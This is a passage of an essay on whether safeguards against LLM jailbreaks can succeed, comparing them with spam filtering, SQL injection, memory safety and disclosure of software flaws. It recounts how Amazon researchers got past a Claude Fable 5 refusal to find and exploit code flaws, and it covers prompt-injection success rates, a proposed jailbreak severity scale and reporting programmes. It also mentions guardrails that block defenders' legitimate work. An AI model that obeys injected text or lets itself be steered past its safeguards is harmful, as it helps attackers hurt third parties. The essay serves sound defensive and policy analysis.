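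Getting caught also makes it harder for spammers to reach anyone's inbox later, because email providers keep a record of the servers and domains that send spam. Since spam earns very little per message, a spammer who loses most of the audience may lose all the profit.

Card fraud detection works in much the same way. The bank's software scores each payment within moments, using details such as the amount, the place and the customer's habits. If a payment looks doubtful, the bank can decline it or ask the customer to confirm it. Customers dispute charges they didn't make, which gives the bank examples of fraud the software missed. The bank can then cancel the card, which makes the stolen number useless, and refund the money, treating the remaining fraud as a cost of doing business.

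### Which conditions hold for language models

Low-compute scoring is the part of spam filtering that applies best to LLMs. Probes use little enough compute to check every exchange, and a false alarm need not be much worse than a legitimate email landing in the spam folder if a weaker model can answer instead.

Constant retraining carries over only partly to LLMs, because developers can update filters quickly but lack the complaints from which Google and the banks learn what got through. A user may report an abusive reply, but someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon will not, and the eventual victims may never learn that a model was involved. Developers have to find these failures themselves, by monitoring conversations or paying red-teamers, or hear about them from outside researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want better reporting channels for this reason.

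Spammers also need far more successes than attackers do. A spammer has to reach huge numbers of people, so a filter that stops 99.9% of messages can ruin the business. An attacker who wants one dangerous document can benefit from a single success. Gleave's point about long cooperation makes this difference smaller, because a serious project requires many answers and the attacker could be caught each time. But a universal jailbreak increases the difference again, because the same method works on one question after another.

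The case also depends on society being able to tolerate the harmful output that gets through. That is plausible for insults and clumsy scam emails, but not for help with a biological attack. For the gravest harms, Gleave says that holding back misuse would mainly give society time to strengthen its other defences, which is a more modest hope than the comparison with spam suggests.

Safeguards that sometimes fail also need a limit on how often an attacker can try. In November 2026, the testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attack seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. One success is far from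 a universal jailbreak, but at these rates the safeguards depend heavily on stopping attackers early.

At present, banning attackers does little to stop them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic had barred customers in China, yet everyone he knew there had a Claude account, because resellers make accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before an account can use the latest model. Attackers would lose the deposit each time they were banned, and honest users would not have to prove who they were. Companies that resell access to several developers' models could also pass on a stable identifier for each customer, so that developers could recognise repeated attempts. Neither measure requires new research, but Gleave warns against underestimating how hard it is to coordinate an industry.

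Finally, developers have to keep investing in safeguards, but they have weaker incentives to do so than banks and email providers. A bank often pays for the fraud it misses, and an email provider annoys its own users when spam gets through. When a model helps someone write ransomware, most of the damage falls on strangers. Governments can shift some of the cost to the developer, as the United States did when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

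Some companies are still working on the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published three months after FAR.AI's tests, has sections on account enforcement, trusted access and resistance to jailbreaks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a less encouraging example. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One jailbreak that worked was already public and had been designed for the previous model. This supports FAR.AI's claim that companies leave known weaknesses open, but it also shows that a developer can release a new model without fixing a weakness it knows about or could easily discover.

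## The case that it cannot

Pessimists think today's safeguards leave the underlying weakness of language models in place. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, David Williams-King, Linh Le, Adam Oberman and Yoshua Bengio compare safety training with several old problems in computer security. They predict that attackers will keep the upper hand until developers find "more principled defenses", meaning defences that rule out a whole class of attack by design, so that defenders don't have to patch each attack as it appears. If they are right, whether attackers keep the upper hand depends largely on whether such a defence is possible for a system that accepts ordinary language.

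### How SQL injection became manageable

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type SQL where the site expects a name and change what the command does. The visitor may then be able to read or alter the whole database. This attack, SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches then pushed developers towards safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites.

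Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. Programmers still sometimes forget to do this, but the repair is then obvious and complete.

Language models have a weakness that looks similar. An application typically gives a model the developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt, followed by text from somewhere else, such as a user's message, an email or a web page. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, in a definition quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Williams-King and colleagues report that one short phrase could override the system prompt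 on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

Nobody has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so it has no separate place for instructions. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give it less authority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text. Willison (2026) describes an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how well models keep track of whose text they are reading. A change of wording that a person would barely notice lowered the average success rate of their attacks from 61% to 10%, whereas a real boundary between instructions and data would not depend on wording.

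Willison (2024), however, insists that prompt injection differs from jailbreaking. In prompt injection, an outsider's text hijacks a model that is working for someone else, while in a jailbreak the attacker is usually the person giving the instructions. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop users from overriding the developer's rules and web pages from hijacking agents. It would not help the model tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. SQL injection may therefore be too encouraging a precedent for harmful requests, because a safeguard has to judge what a request means, and some theorems limit how well any filter can do that.

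David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection and recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers couldn't be trusted with. Ordinary software can enforce that restriction no matter how confused the model becomes. This works well against harmful actions but much less well against harmful text, because dangerous instructions do their damage once somebody reads them.

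### Why natural language resembles unsafe memory

Programs written in C and C++ can write data to memory without checking that it fits in the space set aside for it. Input that is too long may overflow into neighbouring memory, which can hold the addresses that determine which code runs next. An attacker who controls the overflow may be able to take over the program.

In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues reviewed 30 years of defences against this problem, called memory corruption, and concluded that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. One of those protections marked areas of memory as data, so that the processor would not run anything an attacker had placed there. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code that the program already contained. In 2012, contestants at hacking competitions broke into Google's Chrome four times,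 though it was among the most secure browsers written in C++. Williams-King and colleagues cite figures that attribute about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year to memory errors.

Programmers can avoid most of these errors by using a different language. Python and Java prevent a program from writing outside its allotted space, and Rust checks for such mistakes before the program runs. Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting everything in a safe language the most obvious solution but an unrealistic one, because billions of lines of C and C++ already exist and programs such as operating systems need to be fast.

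Williams-King and colleagues conclude that a defender can't win when code and data have no clear boundary and attackers can build inputs of any complexity. Both conditions hold for language models, because the same English sentence can be information in one context and an instruction in another, and there are endless ways to phrase a request. SQL, by contrast, has a small, fixed grammar, so a programmer can tell a database exactly where a user's text belongs in a query.

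The chatbot equivalent of moving to Rust would be to stop accepting free-form language. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), Willison suggested that filtering might work for applications that can manage with a restricted subset of language. A booking system might be one of them, but a general assistant could not be, since people use it because it accepts any request.

However, Szekeres and colleagues also found that the standard protections made memory corruption errors much harder to exploit, and C and C++ are still widely used. A type of flaw can remain unsolved while individual attacks become difficult enough that people can tolerate it. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated, but weaker evidence that most of them cannot be handled routinely.

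### Cheap attacks and late safety

The arms race matters more because the two sides are unequal. Williams-King and colleagues argue that attackers have a large advantage because a new attack is only a new prompt. When the paper was written, bloggers were maintaining lists of working jailbreaks, and researchers could have one model generate attacks on another. A defence took far more work and often failed against attacks it wasn't designed for.

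In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that work on language models could repeat the failures of research on image classifiers. Some 9,000 papers on small changes to pictures that fool these classifiers had not produced a satisfactory lasting defence. They note that later tests showed most of the proposed defences were flawed, often using attacks that were already standard when the defence was published.

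They also explain why the mistake would be harder to catch this time. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a computer with access to an image classifier can efficiently work out which changes will fool it. Prompts are harder to search because words can't be adjusted this way and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. As of early 2025, automated attacks on language models were still weaker than skilled people, so a safeguard that survives one has passed a fairly easy test. But this weakness also counts against the claim that attacks take little effort, because someone has to find them by hand when automated search fails.

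Defenders are also at a disadvantage because models are trained to refuse late in their development, on examples that cover only a small part of what they can respond to. The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* goes further and infers that training taught models narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people do serious harm. Its evidence is that jailbreaks still work even though models seem to recognise certain requests as harmful, no rater would have rewarded answers to them, and companies have every incentive to prevent such answers. One commenter replied that many jailbreaks deceive the model about the circumstances, which would make it gullible rather than indifferent to the rule.

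Williams-King and colleagues compare this late addition of safety to internet routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and the original system requires no proof, so a network can divert other people's traffic by mistake or on purpose. Redesigning the system would be very expensive, so the practical alternative is a secure layer on top. They accept that safety can sometimes be added this way.

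Filters are arguably such a layer, because they sit outside the model and developers can retrain them separately. The paper is mainly about fine-tuning. It was listed in the 2024 NeurIPS programme, so its prediction predates Anthropic's first publication on constitutional classifiers. The prediction has not held for every attacker and every model. Timm and colleagues attacked four flagship models with automated tools and found no universal jailbreak for two of them.

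The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said in a November update that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard that stops 93% of attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

A commenter on the jailbreaking essay gave what may be the best general reply to the arms-race argument. Every password-protected system has an input that defeats it, namely the password, and nobody concludes that passwords are hopeless. A defender only has to make the input too hard to find. But cryptographers can estimate how hard that is from mathematical problems that many people have studied for years, while a filter's developer mostly has to pay people to attack it and see how long they take, and a new method of attack can make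 even a recent estimate worthless.

### Willison's 99% argument

Willison argued in 2022 that when an adversary is involved, "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good". The attacker will look for the remaining 1% and use it every time once they find it. He objected in particular to guarding one language model with another, since nobody fully understands what either will do. A developer who patches a gap with more AI therefore can't tell whether the patch is complete.

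Willison (2025) repeated the argument in answer to the common reply that no security measure is perfect. He pointed to parameterised queries, which stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly. If they were only 99% effective, he wrote, nothing that relied on SQL databases would be safe. When Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards resisted 89% of prompt injection attacks in one test, Willison called the result "really bad". His newsletter article *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, on systems that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, also gives a failing grade to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

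Test results had improved greatly by 2026. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. Willison wrote in June that training seemed to make such attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

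In August Anthropic published results for the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. An outside company made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models, and every attempt failed. Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. If the attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still have produced no successes about one time in 18. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests.

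Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Willison first presented it as prompt injection, then accepted the correction that the model had been misled by its environment and had never followed an attacker's instructions. The episode supports his broader point, since the earlier tests could measure only the kind of attack their designers had thought of.

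One practical reply to the 99% argument is to compare a filter with whatever would replace it. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a plainly dangerous command to approve during their work, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, although he prefers to restrict the files and network connections an agent can reach.

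He had also allowed for exceptions from the start. In 2022 he wrote that 95% might be good enough for some applications, and asked whether anyone should care if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. Much ordinary harmful output, such as insults, is of this kind.

For other harmful requests, the strength of the argument depends on how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Someone who plants malicious text on a thousand web pages loses almost nothing when 990 of them fail, but a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may lose their account, and each failure gives the developer evidence. An attacker who finds or buys a universal jailbreak, however, avoids most of those failures.

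### When one success is too many

Attackers may pursue even an expensive jailbreak if the result could kill thousands of people. Williams-King and colleagues argue that when failure would be catastrophic, engineers need formal methods, which mathematically guarantee how a system will behave. They are mainly concerned with future superintelligent systems, but the same reasoning applies to help with biological weapons. At its limit, this reasoning calls for safeguards that nobody can bypass, an option raised in the dispute over Fable 5.

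NASA is one example of high software standards. It spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines, or $75 a line. Ordinary professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, so a program of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. At NASA's rate, it would have about four. Software problems have still contributed to failed missions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The paper describes several ways to get stronger guarantees for AI. In one, a neural network would have to supply a proof that a proposed action is safe, and a simple program would check the proof. A valid proof holds no matter how clever or untrustworthy the network is. However, someone would first have to define safety mathematically, and the paper acknowledges that human intentions are difficult to formalise. In another, the system would estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm and act cautiously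 when that limit is too high.

Another reply is that risk depends on likelihood as well as severity. Suppose *N* people a year seriously attempt an attack, each has a probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, and the help they get has a probability *q* of making an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. The expected number of additional disasters a year is then *N* × *p* × *q*. A developer can tolerate a larger *p* if *N* and *q* are small, and safeguards can also reduce *N* by making people give up.

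*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might estimate the risk that a model adds despite its safeguards. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many they get per hour of work, then adds the time attackers would lose to account bans. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success rises with time spent, and how long novices are willing to persist. The developer uses these figures to compare the risk with and without the model. For instance, if unguarded help would save a novice 400 hours but getting past the safeguards takes 500, the model is no use to that person, even though its safeguards can be beaten.

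There is some evidence that *q* has been small. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on virology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models with the safety classifiers turned off, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The groups were about equal in size, so the difference is roughly four people against five, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models were from mid-2025, much weaker than those now available.

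The calculation Clymer and colleagues propose also rests on demanding assumptions. It covers novices with less than $30,000, so it leaves out well-funded groups. It assumes that the red team is better at evading safeguards than real attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Williams-King and colleagues doubt that anyone can take the last assumption for granted, because malware often stays harmless when it detects that it is on an analyst's test machine. A jailbreak posted online could also cut the time needed to evade the safeguards from hundreds of hours to a few minutes for everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to keep testing, forecast the risk a month ahead, and restrict access if necessary before the risk passes the agreed limit.

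For the most serious harms, the remaining problem is showing that the risk is low enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a single success. Those attempts would also have to resemble the ones real attackers will make, but nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

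## The view that leaks can be managed like software flaws

Software companies also release products without knowing which attacks people will invent, and they have developed a routine for handling flaws found after release. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company. The flaw gets a catalogue number and a severity score, the company writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once customers have had time to install it. Engineers hurry to fix a serious flaw in a web browser, but hardly anyone concludes that browsers are too dangerous to release.

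Anthropic wants to handle jailbreaks similarly. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent them entirely, and in June 2026 it said that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. It therefore tries to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks that succeed.

People who hold this view agree with the pessimists that new attacks will keep coming, but reject their conclusion. Whether they are right depends on two things that the suspension of Claude Fable 5 tested: how well the repair process works, and whether the people involved can agree on how serious a leak is.

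### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only trusted organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

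Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They gave the models open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but the researchers got around the refusal, and the model identified several of the flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

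On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the finding, according to PBS. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted the order. Because it could not check its users' nationality, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

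The order did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns. The concern was that people could circumvent the safeguards, so the government's condition, taken literally, required safeguards that nobody could circumvent.

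Many security experts thought this was the wrong demand. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". The researchers had asked for help that defenders need every day, so a model that could no longer give it would be worse at repairing software. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

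Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reader, but others shared her view. Dozens of experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although most of them had not seen the paper. Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives, telling CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models.

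Anthropic's main technical argument was that weaker models could do the same work. It tried the Amazon tasks on other models, and many could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the one exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no ability they didn't already have. The results are weaker evidence of what the same technique might have gotten Fable 5 to do on harder code, because flaws already in public catalogues are an easy test for any model. The government may have worried about what else the technique could unlock.

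On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US organisations. Meanwhile Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new classifiers before Anthropic deployed them, according to Paubox, which covers data security in healthcare. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

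The government had settled for less than perfect safeguards. It accepted a fix for one technique and promises of early access to future models, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and more joint research. But it did not announce a general rule, so other developers could not tell what would trigger a similar order. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

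Finding and repairing the leak took less than three weeks. The lack of any agreed way to rate its severity was the more damaging failure. Moussouris did not think it was a bypass, Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak, and the government treated it as a threat to national security.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed a common measure of jailbreak severity when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a draft soon afterwards. It is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic describes five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would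 be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack does the same technique work on? | A single flaw | Many different ones |
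| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn a known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much someone needs to know about prompting language models. A jailbreak might need an expert prompter but produce output that any criminal could use.

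Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by some factor, because adding points then amounts to multiplying factors. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, no matter how easy or famous it is, and a sum can't represent a factor of zero. The draft handles this case with a separate rule that stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

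The total gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own, the developer has no quick way to close the leak, or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another unrepaired one. The developer will often do the scoring, and this rule prevents it from arguing down a high total, although it still chooses the four numbers it adds up.

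### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to log their activity. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

In two of Anthropic's three scenarios, someone jailbreaks a model in that month and uses it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, since the attacker would have had a way into computers around the world that no defender knew about. In the third scenario, someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each scenario, and the level changes only because the attacker's other options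 have improved.

The example also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A technique that could find only this one flaw would score zero for breadth, which would keep its total score low. But in December 2021 Log4Shell was a new and critical flaw in very widely used software, which is one of the draft's reasons for setting a level above the floor.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that existing models could match the results. It would have scored high on the last two axes, because Moussouris found the technique easy and press coverage soon made it public. But the rating depends heavily on the capability gain. If the gain is zero, the other scores don't count, while an assessor who put it at one would count them in full. The government and Anthropic could have used the scale in June and still disagreed, though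 they would have known that they disagreed about the capability gain.

The scale measures a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have, so if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models score as less severe. Those scores fairly describe what each jailbreak adds, but every developer could then rate its own leaks as minor by pointing to the others, while the total danger kept growing.

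### How the scale compares with CVSS

The usual severity score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score comes from fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attack requires a password, and how much of the system's data the attacker could read or change. CVSS has the same five named bands as Anthropic's scale, from none to critical.

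The main difference between CVSS and CJS is how long a score stays accurate. Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10, because the base score describes what the flaw allows on a machine that still has it. A CJS level describes what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time, so it can go out of date within months as other models improve. A developer that used CJS to set priorities would have to keep rescoring old jailbreaks.

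Security teams have also learned not to rely on severity alone. Attackers never use most software flaws, including many with high CVSS scores, so a team that fixes flaws in order of severity wastes effort. Two later systems try to correct this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as whether to patch immediately or wait for the next routine update. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to these systems for lessons about scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic's last two axes partly overlap with EPSS, but EPSS draws on extensive records of real attacks, and no comparable public records exist for jailbreaks.

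The new scale also covers only cyberattacks. Its top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that help experts. For biological weapons, much of the worry is about jailbreaks that help novices, so a scale for biology would need a different first axis.

### Why a retrained filter is not a patch

When programmers repair a software flaw, they can usually point to the lines that caused it. Other people can read the new version, run the old attack against it and see why the attack fails. Developers can't give that kind of explanation for a retrained filter, which is why Willison objected to patching AI with more AI. They can only test the filter on many examples and count the failures.

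Anthropic's figure of over 99% is a count of this kind, and it depends on which variations of the technique are included. It also applies only to the filter, not the model behind it. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still identify the flaws in the Amazon report. The new classifier recognises the request and sends it to a weaker model. A good software patch removes the fault itself, but someone who finds a sufficiently different way to ask Fable 5 may get the same help again.

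The repair also differs from a software patch in that it caused more false positives. Moussouris predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in July criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A software patch can break something that used to work, but programmers don't expect every patch to block more legitimate work.

Filters do have one advantage over patches, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the filter for every user at once. Many owners of vulnerable software take months to install an update, and some never do.

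A repair also has to last. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported a complaint from a researcher who had described seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, the researcher tried one of the two again and found that it still worked with exactly the same prompts. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer reports about this.

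This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how dangerous Claude's answers were. There could also be an innocent explanation, since a jailbreak may fail in one test and succeed in another by chance, or work again when the developer replaces the model. But software companies normally handle this problem by keeping every old attack and running it again before each release, and AI developers could do the same with known jailbreaks at little expense. If the account is accurate, the failure was one of routine maintenance, which this view relies on.

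### Who hears about a jailbreak

A developer can repair only the leaks it knows about. In 1988, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) as an intermediary between researchers and software companies. The centre takes reports from researchers, passes them to every affected company, and publishes an advisory once a fix is available. Researchers usually agree to keep a finding quiet for a few months, but no company can suppress it forever.

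CERT/CC has already recorded jailbreaks in this way. One of its notes lists two that worked, with almost no change in wording, on products from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and DeepSeek. A software flaw seldom affects competing companies' programs unless they share code, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak like these to only one developer leaves the others exposed.

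In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete procedure for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. It relied on the feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gave an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

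OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but to let researchers notify governments and other developers and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms.

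LLM developers have a better case for secrecy than software companies do. Customers who read a software advisory can protect themselves by installing a patch. Chatbot users have nothing to install, and a published jailbreak may still work on other models. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but a weak one for hiding how many jailbreak reports a company has received or how long the fixes took.

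After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that is much closer to normal practice in software. Anyone can submit a finding through HackerOne, a platform many companies use for such reports, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company opened this channel under government pressure, since it has kept the stricter terms for findings about weapons of mass destruction, where the danger is no smaller.

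The cyber programme doesn't pay people who submit jailbreaks through its form, though. Anthropic itself has argued that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Criminals have a use for jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

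Monitoring can catch some jailbreaks that nobody reports. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days partly for this purpose, though it admitted that the policy was unpopular with customers. In September it introduced a system for businesses that monitors automatically without retaining their data, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Investigators can learn less from an automatic alert than from a stored conversation, so the new system may make new jailbreak techniques harder to reconstruct.

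### Who decides how serious it is

Developers mostly grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that boasts about surviving outside tests has a reason to play down any it fails. They add that fear of lawsuits may discourage a company from even acknowledging a report, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper is a researcher who submits jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Their account of the incentives is still plausible, and Gleave says that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings too.

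Self-grading is a wider problem in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety policies of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, clear decision-makers and "genuinely independent audits". Outsiders can check some claims without a company's records. For example, the tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* supported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak. But such tests can't show how a company handles the reports it receives.

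The industry has made some progress towards a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS and listed capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These three closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to call a jailbreak minor when another had rated the same technique as severe, but the companies would still do the grading themselves.

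Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one public standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, but it works only if developers choose to respond. The White House launched its own clearinghouse that month, which Moussouris describes as a body for coordinating repairs to open-source software and critical infrastructure. It handles flaws that models find in other programs, not flaws in the models' safeguards.

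Microsoft helped draft Anthropic's scale, and its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, goes further by calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with more outside scrutiny as the risks grow. Such tests would give governments their own evidence about a model's safeguards, which would have helped US officials in June. They would help less with a jailbreak discovered a month after release, when a developer, a researcher and a government may again disagree about how dangerous it is.

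## Do the layers fail separately or together?

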